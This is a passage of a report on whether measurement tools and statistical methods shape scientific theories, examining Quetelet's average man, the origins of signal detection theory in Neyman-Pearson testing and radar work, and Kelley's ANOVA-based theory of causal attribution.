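# Whether measurement tools and statistical methods shape the theories a science produces

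## The question, and how a case can be judged

Scientists use instruments to gather data and statistical methods to decide what the data show. Historians, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether these tools also shape scientific theories. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that psychologists took several of their best-known theories of the mind from their statistical methods and computers. Others answer that theory comes first, because nobody can build an instrument, choose what to measure or read the result without a theory. A third group thinks that tools and theories develop together. In one of the oldest cases in the dispute, a nineteenth-century astronomer turned a method for handling measurement errors into a theory of society.

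### Quetelet's average man

Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874) was a Belgian mathematician who went to Paris in 1823 to prepare for the building of an observatory in Brussels. There he met Laplace, Fourier and Poisson. Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, credits them with inspiring the core of his later theories. All three worked on probability, and astronomers already relied on a branch of it, the theory of errors. An astronomer who measures a star's position many times gets different numbers, although the star has one position. Each measurement is y = V + e, where V is the true value and e is the error. If the errors are accidental, meaning that a measurement is as likely to be too large as too small, they mostly cancel in the average. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so the average of a hundred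 measurements is ten times as precise as a single one. The errors follow a bell-shaped curve, which statisticians now call the normal distribution.

Quetelet applied this curve to people. Armatte (2010), in *Statut de la Dispersion*, follows the argument through a letter that Quetelet published in 1846. If someone measured the chest of a statue of a gladiator a thousand times, the results would form a bell curve around the true circumference, and half of them might lie within a millimetre of the average (Quetelet's "probable error"). If a living man replaced the statue, his breathing would add to the error, and the curve would widen but keep its shape. If a thousand sculptors instead copied the statue and each copy were measured once, the sculptors' slips would widen the curve again. Quetelet then said that someone had already done this experiment with living copies. An Edinburgh medical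 journal had printed the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers, which ranged from about 33 to 48 inches, averaged a little above 40, and also formed a bell curve. Quetelet claimed that nobody could tell this series from 5,738 clumsy measurements of one man.

Quetelet treated the average soldier like a star's true position, and actual soldiers as nature's inaccurate copies of him. He called this figure *l'homme moyen*, the average man, and made him the "centre of gravity" of a new science, social physics. He seriously regarded the average man as an ideal. Donnelly (2016), in *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science*, quotes him as writing that whatever departed from the average man would constitute "deformity and disease".

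The bell curve fits the soldiers' chest measurements well enough, but the fit doesn't show that the soldiers are copies of something. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued in 1885 that the average of repeated observations is real, because a single object lies behind all of them, while the average of a population is a fiction that stands in for a group. Armatte adds that the two kinds of variation differ in size. Quetelet guessed a probable error of one millimetre for the statue and calculated 33 millimetres for the soldiers. Astronomers also kept shrinking their errors by improving their instruments, from 30 arcminutes with the medieval Jacob's staff to 2 arcseconds by 1744, whereas a better tape measure will not make soldiers more alike.

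In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), Gigerenzer treats Quetelet's work as a clear instance of a tool becoming a theory. There and in *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?* (2023), he also traces the idea's influence on physics. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann read Quetelet and reasoned that gas molecules might resemble his citizens, unpredictable individually but predictable in large numbers, and statistical mechanics grew out of that idea.

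The average man, however, is older than the fitted curve. Hankins (1908), in *Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician*, found that Quetelet first presented the average man in an 1831 memoir on human growth, which gave average heights at each age. He expressly described people as grouped around the average man according to a definite law only much later. The online collection *Tales of Statisticians* dates his first publication on the symmetrical spread of physical traits to 1844. Still, he already knew the theory of errors in 1828, when he published a popular book on probability that borrowed heavily from Laplace and Fourier. Porter (1985), in *The Mathematics of Society*, argues that Quetelet also wanted to imitate Laplace's celestial mechanics down to its concepts and vocabulary, and "centre of gravity" is a term from mechanics. Jahoda says that nobody knows what prompted him to connect astronomy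 with society. The safest reading is that the error law gave Quetelet his account of why people differ from the average man, and that the idea of the average man itself came from more than one source.

### Four things that "shape" can mean

In this report, a tool is an instrument or method of analysis that scientists use to produce, process or judge data, such as a thermometer, a significance test or a computer program. A theory is an account of what exists in some domain and how it works, which is used to explain observations. Gigerenzer's argument concerns only tools that scientists themselves use. The philosopher John Searle recalled being assured, when he was growing up, that the brain was a telephone switchboard. That comparison falls outside the argument because psychologists did not analyse their data with switchboards.

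Two further terms come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 separated the context of discovery from the context of justification. Discovery is having a new idea, and justification is testing and defending it. Schickore (2007) notes in *Genres of justification* that some philosophers have celebrated the distinction as the hallmark of a philosophical approach to science, while others have condemned it as ambiguous and damaging. Many readers took it to describe two stages, first the idea and then the test. Gigerenzer objects that scientists do both at every stage of an inquiry, and that Reichenbach never put them in a fixed order. Gigerenzer's own thesis depends on the two overlapping, because he argues that people get new ideas from the methods they use to test old ones.

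To say that tools shape theories can mean at least four things:

- A tool makes new data possible. Someone had to put a tape around several thousand soldiers before anyone could draw the curve of their chests.
- A tool decides which questions people ask and which data they collect. The error curve needs many measurements of the same trait, so a follower of Quetelet gathers chest sizes by the thousand and has little use for a close study of one man. Quetelet even wanted his observers to be standard and interchangeable, as Donnelly shows.
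- A tool supplies the concepts of the theory. "True value" and "error" belonged to the astronomers' method before they belonged to a doctrine about people.
- A tool makes a community ready to accept the theory. Readers who handle error curves every day will find a society of errors less strange than readers who do not.

Gigerenzer's thesis is that tools shape the concepts in a theory and whether scientists accept it. Hardly anyone denies that tools make data possible or influence which data people collect. Someone who believes that theory comes first can grant both, since on that view scientists use a theory to decide which instrument to build, and the data from the instrument then bear on the theory. The disagreement is over whether the content of the theory also comes from the tools. In Gigerenzer's argument, new kinds of data are a consequence of the theory, because psychologists who picture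 the mind as a statistical procedure look for the kind of input that the procedure can process.

### The tools-to-theories heuristic

A heuristic of discovery is a strategy for finding new ideas. It has more structure than a lucky guess and promises less than a logic that would generate theories by rule. The one Gigerenzer proposes has two steps, which he restates in *How to Explain Behavior?* (2019):

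1. Discovery. Once a new tool has become part of a scientist's daily practice, it suggests new theoretical analogies and concepts.
2. Acceptance. Once someone has proposed such a theory, a scientific community is more likely to accept it if its members also use the tool.

The steps don't always occur together. If a researcher draws a theory from a tool that nobody else in the field uses, the heuristic predicts that the theory will fail to catch on, whatever its merits. Theorists also differ in how much they borrow from a tool. Some attribute a whole formal procedure to the mind, while others adopt little more than its vocabulary.

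Gigerenzer applies the claim only to a particular group of cognitive theories, a limit that his critics and admirers both tend to forget. Psychologists developed these theories after the "cognitive revolution" of the 1950s and 1960s, when they went back to explaining behaviour by mental processes. He suggests parallels in other sciences but does not argue them in detail. Astronomers came to depend on the mechanical clock, and people came to think of the universe as clockwork. Physiologists who worked with instruments for recording electric current began to speak of "muscle current" and "nerve current".

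The second limit is that a theory that originates in a tool is not "ipso facto" a bad theory, he writes, and the history of science contains many good ones that began this way. A critic who knows that a theory came from a tool can look for assumptions that may have come with it without anyone choosing them. In *The crowbar model of method and its implications*, a philosophical paper that discusses the heuristic, Nickles (2019) sees a rough long-term trade-off between how fast a science innovates and how confidently one can read its theories as literal descriptions of the world. If that is right, a tool could be an excellent source of theories without giving scientists much reason to believe them.

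### Rival accounts of where theories come from

On the inductive account, theories are generalisations from data. Gigerenzer attributes this view to Reichenbach and the Vienna Circle. Their main example was Einstein's special theory of relativity, which Reichenbach presented as the result of close adherence to experimental facts, above all Albert Michelson's measurements of the speed of light. The historian Gerald Holton later examined the documents and concluded that Michelson's results had played only a slight part in the discovery, a view Einstein himself shared. The case shows how easily people can credit data afterwards as the origin of an idea, though one failed example does not refute the inductive account.

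Karl Popper held nearly the opposite view to the inductivists. He argued that theories are free guesses, and that they are scientific if they are then severely tested. How someone arrived at a guess was, for him, a question for psychology and irrelevant to the logic of science. Inductivists treat tools as a way to gather facts and Popper treated them as a way to test theories, but neither account allows tools to contribute to a theory's content.

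Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn attacked the idea that observation is neutral. Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Tycho sees the sun rise over a fixed earth, while Kepler sees the earth turn. Kuhn argued in 1961 that measurement in physics is seldom fruitful before there is a theory to guide it. He later wrote that scientists see new things through familiar instruments after a change of theory. Philosophers call this dependence of observations and instruments on existing theories theory-ladenness. It is the main philosophical support for the theory-first view, which comes in two versions. One says that theory has in fact preceded and directed measurement. The other says that it ought to, whatever happened in the past.

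Ian Hacking and Peter Galison moved the emphasis back to the laboratory. Hacking argued in 1983 that experimentation has a life of its own and that some observation is free of theory. Galison studied high-energy physicists and described the web of instruments, habits and beliefs that determines when an experiment is over. Gigerenzer places himself with them, but he also values theory, and in his 2023 article he criticizes psychologists for avoiding precise theories. He takes his motto there from the physicist Robert Millikan, who said in 1924 that science walks on two feet, theory and experiment, and that sometimes one goes first and sometimes the other.

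Every tool has some theory in it, but this does not settle the matter against Gigerenzer, because a tool that contains theory about one subject can still be the source of a theory about another. An astronomer who averages his readings assumes, about measuring, that there is a single true value and that many small causes push the readings either way. When Quetelet applied the method to soldiers, these assumptions became claims about human beings. Evidence against Gigerenzer in a given case would show that a theory of the same subject had guided people to the tool, or had already contained what the tool supposedly supplied.

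### Five questions for each case

A similarity between a tool and a theory is, by itself, weak evidence that the tool shaped the theory. Two people can arrive at the same mathematics independently, and a theorist can describe an old idea in the vocabulary of a new method. The following questions are working tests for telling these possibilities apart. Gigerenzer relies on versions of most of them, though he does not present them as a list.

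1. Was the tool in routine use before the theory?
2. Does the theory contain traits of the tool that the data did not demand?
3. Did the kind of data collected change afterwards?
4. Was there another route to the same theory?
5. Were those who accepted it users of the tool?

The claim fails for a given case if the tool was not already in routine use. Routine use is only weak evidence for the claim, though, because many tools are in routine use at any time. Quetelet's case meets the condition, since astronomers had long worked with the theory of errors.

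The case that a tool shaped a theory is stronger when the theory has features that make sense as part of the method but that the phenomena did not require. Gigerenzer calls these features the tool's "fingerprints." One example is Quetelet's idea that chest measurements vary around a single true value, as if the men were imperfect copies of one original. Many small independent causes that add together will produce a bell curve whether or not there is an original, so the idea of copying must have come from somewhere other than the chest measurements.

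His case is weaker on new data. Quetelet spent decades organising the mass collection of numbers, but the French government had begun to publish annual crime statistics in 1826, and Hankins shows that Quetelet was already struck by their regularity in 1828. Some of the figures came before the theory and helped to prompt it.

Whether scientists could have reached the same theory without the tool is the hardest question to answer fairly. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of perceptual judgement with the same formal structure as signal detection theory, a later account of perception that psychologists modelled on a statistical test. Neither he nor his followers described the perceiver as a statistician who weighs the consequences of two kinds of error. Gigerenzer concludes that the mathematics was not enough and that the interpretation had to come from the familiar test.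 A sceptic could reply that psychologists already had most of the formal content without it. Each is partly right, and the answer depends on whether "the same theory" means the same equations or the same interpretation of them.

Gigerenzer's best evidence that tools affect whether a theory is accepted comes from a theory that was at first rejected. In the early 1940s Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, proposed that the perceptual system works as an "intuitive statistician" that calculates correlations between cues and the things they indicate. Experimental psychologists rejected the idea. Correlation was the method of a rival camp, the students of individual differences, and one critic, Ernest Hilgard, called it "an instrument of the devil". The idea succeeded only after experimenters had adopted significance tests, and in a version that replaced correlations with those tests. The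 episode is suggestive, but Gigerenzer admits that he knows of only one like it. The evidence from successful theories is also hard to interpret. By 1955 more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading psychology journals used inferential statistics, so almost anyone who accepted a new theory in those years would have used the tool. Knowing that a theory's supporters used the tool is informative only where they can be compared with non-users.

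Quetelet had plenty of those. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle spread his fame abroad with *History of Civilization in England*, which began to appear in 1857. Buckle used Quetelet's figures on murder and suicide to argue that history obeys laws. According to Jahoda, the historical narrative that followed contained no statistics. But Buckle took from Quetelet the steadiness of the yearly totals, which he could use without the error curve.

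## Signal detection theory: a statistical test becomes an account of perception

Gigerenzer's first full example is signal detection theory, a theory of how people decide whether a faint tone or a dim light was present. It entered psychology in 1954, and *Statistical Decision Theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) ranks it as by far the dominant model in psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. The theory describes the observer as someone who tests a statistical hypothesis.

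### The fixed threshold

Before 1954 most psychologists explained detection with the idea of a threshold, which goes back at least to Johann Friedrich Herbart in 1834. In this view, a person hears a tone only if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed level, the absolute threshold. A person can tell two weights apart only if the difference between their effects exceeds another fixed amount, the differential threshold. Edward Titchener, an early experimental psychologist, believed that differential thresholds were the long-sought elements of the mind, and counted about 44,000 of them.

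The threshold idea has a consequence for how experimenters treat mistakes. Suppose a listener hears a burst of noise on every trial, with a faint tone added on half of them, and answers yes or no. A "yes" when the tone was there is a hit, and a "yes" when it wasn't is a false alarm. If a tone below the threshold leaves no trace, every false alarm must be a guess. Say the tone crosses the threshold on a proportion p of the tone trials, and the listener guesses "yes" on a proportion g of all the other trials. The hit rate is then h = p + (1 − p)g, and the false-alarm rate is f = g. Solving for p gives

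p = (h − f) / (1 − f),

the hit rate "corrected for guessing". On this view false alarms carry no information about hearing. They show only how freely the listener guesses.

### The Neyman-Pearson test

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed their test in the late 1920s and early 1930s as a rule for choosing between two hypotheses. For example, a shopkeeper might have to accept or return a shipment of lamps after testing a few. The shipment is either sound (hypothesis H0) or defective (H1).

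1. For each hypothesis, the shopkeeper works out how the average life of the tested lamps would vary from sample to sample. This gives two curves, which overlap because a sound shipment can yield an unlucky sample.
2. She tests a sample and divides the probability of the result under H1 by its probability under H0. This number is the likelihood ratio.
3. She compares the ratio with a cut-off that she set beforehand. If the ratio is higher, she returns the shipment, and otherwise she keeps it.

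Wherever she puts the cut-off, she will sometimes return a sound shipment (a Type I error) and sometimes keep a defective one (a Type II error). Moving the cut-off makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, and only more or better measurements can reduce both. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for any given rate of Type I errors, no rule makes fewer Type II errors than a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. But their proof doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, which depends on how bad each mistake would be for her.

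### The observer as a statistician

In *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954), Wilson Tanner and John Swets, who worked together at the University of Michigan, replaced the fixed threshold with a decision based on uncertain evidence. In their theory, every trial produces some internal evidence, whether or not a signal is present, and the amount varies at random. The distribution of evidence for signal plus noise overlaps the distribution for noise alone but is centred higher. The observer picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and says "yes" when the evidence exceeds it.

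| Neyman-Pearson test | Signal detection theory |
|---|---|
| Distribution of results if H0 is true | Distribution of internal evidence from noise alone |
| Distribution of results if H1 is true | Distribution of internal evidence from signal plus noise |
| Likelihood ratio of the result | Likelihood ratio of the evidence |
| Cut-off set by the statistician | Criterion set by the observer |
| Type I error | False alarm |
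| Type II error | Miss |
| Costs of the two errors | Costs and rewards that move the criterion |

The parallel was deliberate. Tanner (1961) described the framework in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* as "the general model of testing statistical hypotheses". According to Gigerenzer, he later called it a "Neyman-Pearson" detector, and in unpublished flowcharts he drew a little statistician inside the brain.

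Tanner also set out how a perfect observer would decide. Let A be the set of inputs to which the observer answers "yes". The observer wants many hits and few false alarms, and so chooses A to maximise

P_SN(A) − W · P_N(A),

where P_SN(A) is the hit rate, P_N(A) is the false-alarm rate, and W is the weight given to false alarms. Each input x contributes f_SN(x) − W · f_N(x) to the total, where f_SN and f_N are the likelihoods of x with and without the signal. The total is largest if the observer includes every input whose contribution is positive and leaves out every input whose contribution is negative. That means answering "yes" when the likelihood ratio f_SN(x)/f_N(x) is at least W.

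If only accuracy matters, W is the number of noise trials divided by the number of signal trials. With a tone on one trial in four, W is 3, so the observer should report a tone only when the evidence is at least three times as likely with the tone as without it. If a miss is also three times as bad as a false alarm, W falls to 1.

### Two observers with the same hearing

Suppose two people each get 100 trials with a faint tone and 100 without. Observer A reports 84 of the tones and gives 16 false alarms, while Observer B reports 98 and gives 50. A is right on 168 of the 200 trials (84%) and B on 148 (74%), so A seems to hear better.

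Signal detection theory splits the performance into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. In the standard version, where both curves are normal and equally wide,

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1, z(.16) is about −1 and z(.98) is a little over 2. For A, d′ is 0.99 + 0.99, or about 2, and c is 0. For B, d′ is 2.05 − 0, again about 2, and c is about −1. The two people hear equally well, but B says "yes" more readily, with a cut-off one standard deviation lower. At that cut-off, noise alone is seven or eight times as likely as a tone to have produced the evidence. B's policy would make sense for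 someone for whom a miss is seven or eight times as bad as a false alarm.

A believer in thresholds would take the same 400 answers and correct the hits for guessing, which reverses the order:

| Measure | Observer A | Observer B | Who hears better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 84% | 74% | A |
| Hit rate corrected for guessing | .81 | .96 | B |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 | Neither, to speak of |

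Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, argued that every measure of this kind, even the plain percentage, depends on theory. For each measure, he plotted all the combinations of hits and false alarms that earn the same score, which form a line called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Using a measure assumes that an observer who becomes more or less willing to say "yes" will move along that line. For percentage correct the line is straight because, with equal numbers of signal and noise trials, each extra false alarm must be offset by one extra hit to keep the score the same. The correction for guessing also gives a straight line. The line for d′ is bowed, because each further hit brings more false alarms as the observer becomes more willing to say "yes". Real observers produce bowed lines in many kinds of task, so Swets gave the threshold measures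 a near-failing D. He gave d′ only a C, because it assumes that the signal and noise curves are equally wide and the data often show that they aren't.

A single pair of rates isn't enough to decide between the accounts, as Ashby and Wenger acknowledge. The model will fit any two rates perfectly because it has two adjustable numbers, d′ and the cut-off. The evidence for it comes from changing the conditions. A stronger signal mostly changes d′, while a change in rewards and penalties mostly changes the cut-off.

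A forced-choice task also tests the two accounts. Suppose A and B each hear two intervals and must say which one contains the tone. Signal detection theory predicts that each will be right on about 92% or 93% of trials, while the threshold account predicts about 90% for A and 98% for B. David Green, who developed the theory further with Swets, recalls in *A homily on signal detection theory* (2020) that he joined the Michigan team as an undergraduate. According to Acoustics Today (2021), he proved that the score on this two-interval test equals the area under the ROC whatever the shape of the curves. Bell-shaped curves are therefore convenient for the theory but not necessary.

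*Contrast discrimination*, a later paper on vision, describes an experiment by Swets and colleagues in which a light appeared in one of four intervals. Observers chose the interval in which they thought it had appeared, then made a second choice. If the first choice was wrong because the light never crossed the threshold, the second should have been a blind guess among the remaining three intervals. Second choices were better than chance, so observers had some information about lights below the supposed threshold. The simplest form of signal detection theory also failed to fit the results, and Swets's group had to assume that the evidence varies more when the signal is stronger.

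### Gigerenzer's evidence

Tanner and Swets did not get their theory by generalising from results. Gigerenzer points out that they conceded at the start that it "appears to be inconsistent with the large quantity of existing data on this subject", and then criticised the form of those data. This concession is hard to reconcile with the inductive account of discovery, but it is weaker evidence that the idea came from a tool, because a free guess of the kind Popper described might have conflicted with the data just as badly. The part-by-part match between the theory and the statistical test, together with Tanner's own description of what he was doing, is better evidence for the tool.

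A new theory can also change what experimenters ask. After 1954, many psychologists looked for ways to move an observer's criterion, which nobody who believes in a fixed threshold would do. Gigerenzer says the theory also produced a new kind of data. As far as he can tell, experimenters did not commonly set out to collect both false alarms and misses before inferential statistics became standard.

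Researchers were already using false alarms before signal detection theory. Acoustics Today notes that Fechner and many psychologists after him had suggested correcting hits for false alarms. Swets lists a measure from 1938 that subtracted false alarms from hits, and a percentage-correct score for tornado forecasts from 1884, which required counting the forecasts that proved false. Signal detection theory treated false alarms as half of the evidence rather than as a flaw in the hit rate, and gave experimenters a reason to produce them on purpose by changing the payoffs.

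Signal detection theory changed how researchers could interpret older vigilance data, in which people who watched a screen for hours reported fewer and fewer of the signals. The decline could mean that their perception got worse, as was natural to suppose, or that they became more reluctant to say "yes". According to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, two studies by Broadbent and Gregory found greater reluctance and no fall in sensitivity (d′). A later review co-written by Swets found more than ten further studies with no loss of sensitivity, but also several in which it declined.

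Tanner's own research gives a clearer case of a concept that came out of the model. He calculated how well ideal observers would perform with varying degrees of uncertainty about the tone, and compared human listeners with them. The human results cut across several of the calculated lines instead of following one. Tanner suggested that the listeners remembered the tone imperfectly, and better when it was loud. His group then added a continuous tone of the same frequency and phase to the noise, so that listeners no longer had to remember the frequency or phase. The slope of their results now agreed with one of the calculated lines, although the results were still displaced from it. Tanner warned physiologists who might look for this memory in the brain that "the concept of memory arises from the model, not the data".

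### How psychologists came to use statistics

The rest of Gigerenzer's evidence concerns timing. Fechner had included tests of hypotheses in a statistical work published in 1897, and William Gosset published the t-test in 1908, but experimental psychologists took little interest in such tests before 1940. By the early 1950s, half the psychology departments at leading American universities taught Ronald Fisher's statistical methods and required their graduate students to study inferential statistics. Editors of major journals came to demand significance tests. By 1955, most experimental articles used inferential statistics, and Gigerenzer takes that year as a rough date for when the tool had become an institution.

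Tanner and Swets published in 1954, which seems to put the theory before the tool, but the gap is too small to matter much. Gigerenzer himself calls his date for the tool rough, and a count described in *Information Processing*, a paper on the language and tools of cognitive psychology, puts the change a little earlier. Rucci and Tweney tracked the t-test and analysis of variance in major psychology journals from 1935 to 1952 and concluded that analysis of variance was the most common technique in experimental research by the end of that period. They also warned against assuming that the technique had changed the research, because they thought it just as plausible that psychology had developed enough to be ready for it.

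A more serious difficulty is that the test psychologists used every day was not quite the one Tanner attributed to the listener. Gigerenzer describes the 1950s routine as an unacknowledged mixture of Fisher's ideas and those of Neyman and Pearson, applied mechanically. Fisher thought Type II errors had no place in scientific inference and belonged, if anywhere, in technology. Psychologists checking whether a result reached conventional significance did not usually weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss. Yet signal detection theory differs from older theories of detection precisely because it includes those consequences and a movable cut-off.

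Gigerenzer uses two comparisons to support the link with the spread of statistics. One is Thurstone's 1927 model, which has two overlapping normal curves but doesn't mention costs or a cut-off. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce reviewed the model fifty years later and found it hard to believe that Thurstone had shown no awareness of the small step of adding them. Gigerenzer argues that Thurstone couldn't see this step because psychologists did not yet think in terms of statistical decisions.

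A simpler explanation, though, is that Thurstone may have left out a cut-off because his problem didn't require one, rather than because he lacked the statistical tool. His model, the law of comparative judgment, deals with people who compare two things, such as two weights, and they can just pick whichever feels heavier. A cut-off becomes necessary when the experimenter presents one thing at a time and asks whether the signal was there.

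Gigerenzer's other comparison is Brunswik's failed proposal that perception works like a statistician who calculates correlations. The order of events fits the discovery half of the heuristic well, because Brunswik changed his method before he changed his theory of the mind. In the late 1930s he was studying perceptual constancy, such as the way a person's apparent size stays much the same as he walks away. He stopped measuring it with ratios he had devised and began to calculate correlations. He didn't begin to describe the perceiver as an intuitive statistician until the 1940s, and he needed several years to state the analogy clearly.

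The rejection of Brunswik's idea is harder to interpret. Hilgard attacked correlation in 1955, a year after Tanner and Swets published, so experimental psychologists encountered two statistical theories of perception at nearly the same time and embraced the one that resembled their own methods. But the two theories also differed in other ways. Tanner and Swets offered a number that any laboratory could calculate from yes and no answers, whereas Gigerenzer grants that Brunswik's colleagues found his analogy hard to understand. Interest in Brunswik's correlational models did increase in the mid-1960s, after his death.

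### Fechner and the error law

Half of signal detection theory is much older. Link (1994), in *Rediscovering the Past*, argues that Gustav Fechner, a former professor of physics who published *Elements of Psychophysics* in 1860, was the first to apply the normal law of error to human judgement. If a person repeatedly lifts weights of 20 and 18 grams, the lighter one will sometimes feel heavier. Fechner treated each sensation as a measurement with a random error, and so applied to one person's sensations the equation that Quetelet had taken from the astronomers. If the errors follow the normal curve, the proportion of wrong answers shows how far apart the two sensations lie, in units of their variability. The measure d′ uses the same reasoning. *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited*, a recent paper on decision models, describes Fechner's theory as substantially foreshadowing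 the modern one and traces it to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss's 1809 account of measurement error.

According to Link, Fechner's theory of judgement disappeared despite its success, while his name stayed attached to thresholds. Response bias, the willingness to say "yes", was added later and revived such theories. This history weakens Gigerenzer's account of a clean break in the 1950s, but it is consistent with Fechner's theory having come from a tool. Astronomers and physicists had used the error law for decades to handle their readings, and Fechner turned it into a claim about what happens in a person who lifts a weight. His case meets the first condition for a tools-to-theories episode at least as well as Tanner's does.

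Fechner's borrowing also held up better than Quetelet's. The sensations Fechner studied came from a real 20-gram weight, whereas Quetelet's soldiers were not copies of any real man, and researchers can look in the nerves for the noise Fechner assumed. Tanner describes how R. Fitzhugh, at Johns Hopkins University, counted the nerve impulses from a cat's eye after flashes of different strengths and after no flash. Fitzhugh obtained a separate distribution for each, as the theory requires. The distributions were lopsided rather than bell-shaped, but Tanner thought this harmless because the analysis works for any scale of evidence that can be transformed to make them normal.

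### The route through radar

The criterion came to psychology from engineering. During the Second World War, radar and sonar operators had to decide whether a blip was an enemy or only clutter, and Ashby and Wenger trace the vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms to that work. After the war, the Electronic Defense Group, a research unit at Michigan, took up the mathematics. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must say whether it contains a signal or only noise. They asked what method the observer should use and what electronic receiver would carry it out. Because noise is random, they could treat the two possibilities as statistical hypotheses and draw on the theory for testing them.

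Tanner belonged to the same circle, and used the ideal receiver as a model for a human being. In *The human use of information*, Tanner and Swets (1954) say explicitly that they based their theory of vision on the theory of signal detectability and, more generally, statistical decision theory. They also reported two experiments in which observers came close to the behaviour that would earn them the most. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were combining the same ideas at about the same time. Ashby and Wenger, citing a history of the theory by the psychologist John Wixted, add that electrical engineers had already considered photographic film and television tubes as models of the human visual system in the 1940s.

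The radar history refutes part of Gigerenzer's account. The growth of significance testing in psychology journals between 1940 and 1955 does not explain how Tanner and Swets found their theory, since nearby engineers were supplying a fuller version of the statistics, one that also weighed the consequences of errors. His general claim survives if it applies to the people who turned the statistics into a theory of perception. The Michigan group used statistical decision theory to separate signals from noise before it became a theory of hearing. They borrowed the rule for judging uncertain data rather than a radar receiver's wiring, and that rule is a tool in Gigerenzer's sense. This answers a possible objection that the receiver is an engineer's device, closer to the telephone switchboard that Searle remembered than to a psychologist's statistics.

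The parts of signal detection theory have fairly clear origins. The two overlapping curves come from the law of measurement error and had been in psychology since 1860. The movable cut-off and the weighing of the consequences of errors came from the theory of statistical tests in the 1950s. The cut-off soon had its own supporting data, since observers shift their answers when the payoffs change.

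There is less support for the idea that the observer reasons like a statistician. Gigerenzer thinks this idea gave probability a new meaning. In Thurstone's model, probability represents what the experimenter doesn't know, and someone with complete knowledge of the observer wouldn't need it. In signal detection theory, the observer lacks knowledge and has to work with probabilities. But Ashby and Wenger show that an observer who calculates likelihood ratios will give the same answers as one who says "yes" to anything above a certain loudness, as long as the likelihood ratio rises with loudness, which it always does in the standard model. Calculating a likelihood ratio is the clearest sign of the statistical tool in the theory, but answers alone cannot show that anyone does it.

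Psychologists could adopt the theory without believing that the mind works like a statistician. According to a 2015 history of hearing research in Acoustics Today, behaviourism, which distrusted private mental events, was then a dominant theme in psychology, and many hearing researchers shared its demand for observable behaviour and clear definitions. Their familiarity with statistical tests may have helped them accept signal detection theory, but they also had a practical reason to accept it, because it gave them measurements more precise than almost any that psychologists had obtained before.

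## Everyday reasoning as statistics: causal attribution and judgement research

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley used the analysis of variance, a statistical method, to describe how people explain each other's behaviour. Gigerenzer counts this as a second case, after signal detection theory, in which a whole statistical technique became a model of a mental process. He also argues that psychologists' habits with statistics carried over into later research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who compared everyday judgements with the rules of probability and often found the judgements wrong.

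### Kelley's theory of attribution

Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the variation in a set of results among the conditions that might have produced it. Suppose John and Mary each watch two comedians on two evenings, and someone counts their laughs.

| | Comedian A, Monday | Comedian A, Friday | Comedian B, Monday | Comedian B, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 11 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
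| Mary | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The average is 6. Squaring each number's distance from 6 and adding the squares gives 132, which measures the total variation. Comedian A gets 10 laughs on average and Comedian B gets 2. Both are 4 away from 6, so the difference between the comedians accounts for 8 × 4² = 128 of the 132. John and Mary both average 6, so the difference between them accounts for nothing. The difference between the evenings accounts for 2, and the remaining 2 is an interaction, because John laughed less on Friday and Mary didn't. A researcher would use an F test to judge whether the comedians' share is larger than chance would produce.

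Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes in much the same way. To explain why John laughed at a comedian, they use three kinds of information:

- Consensus: whether other people laugh at this comedian too.
- Distinctiveness: whether John laughs at this comedian but at hardly any others.
- Consistency: whether John has laughed at this comedian on other occasions.

If all three are high, people should conclude that the comedian is funny. If consistency is high but the other two are low, meaning that only John laughs and he laughs at everybody, they should conclude that the cause lies in John. If consistency is low, they should attribute his laughter to the circumstances.

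McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested these predictions on Yale undergraduates. Sixty-four of them read 16 short reports, such as "John laughs at the comedian", each with one of the eight combinations of high and low levels of the three kinds of information. Another 23 read the reports without this information. The students said whether the cause was probably something about the person, the stimulus, the circumstances or some combination. All three kinds of information affected their answers. McArthur used analysis of variance on the answers, partly because she found it less cumbersome than the alternative.

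### What ANOVA added to the theory

When Kelley published his theory, about 70% of experimental articles in psychology already used ANOVA. The theory drew more than 900 references within a decade. Gigerenzer finds three traces of ANOVA in it.

The first trace is the use of frequency data. ANOVA needs repeated observations, so experimenters began to tell people how often things happened. Frequencies had played no role in the earlier work of Albert Michotte, who showed people moving dots and asked what they saw, or in that of Jean Piaget, who studied children's ideas of cause. The second is a narrower idea of causes. Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking, while Kelley's theory deals only with the kind that an ANOVA can detect. The third is the emphasis on inference. Michotte thought that people who watch one dot launch another perceive the causation directly.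 Psychologists, however, use ANOVA to reason from data to hypotheses, and in Kelley's theory ordinary people do the same.

These differences are real, but some could come from the change in subject matter. An observer may see one dot push another, but can't tell from a single laugh whether John is easily amused. That requires knowing how John behaves at other times, whether or not the observer knows Fisher's statistical methods.

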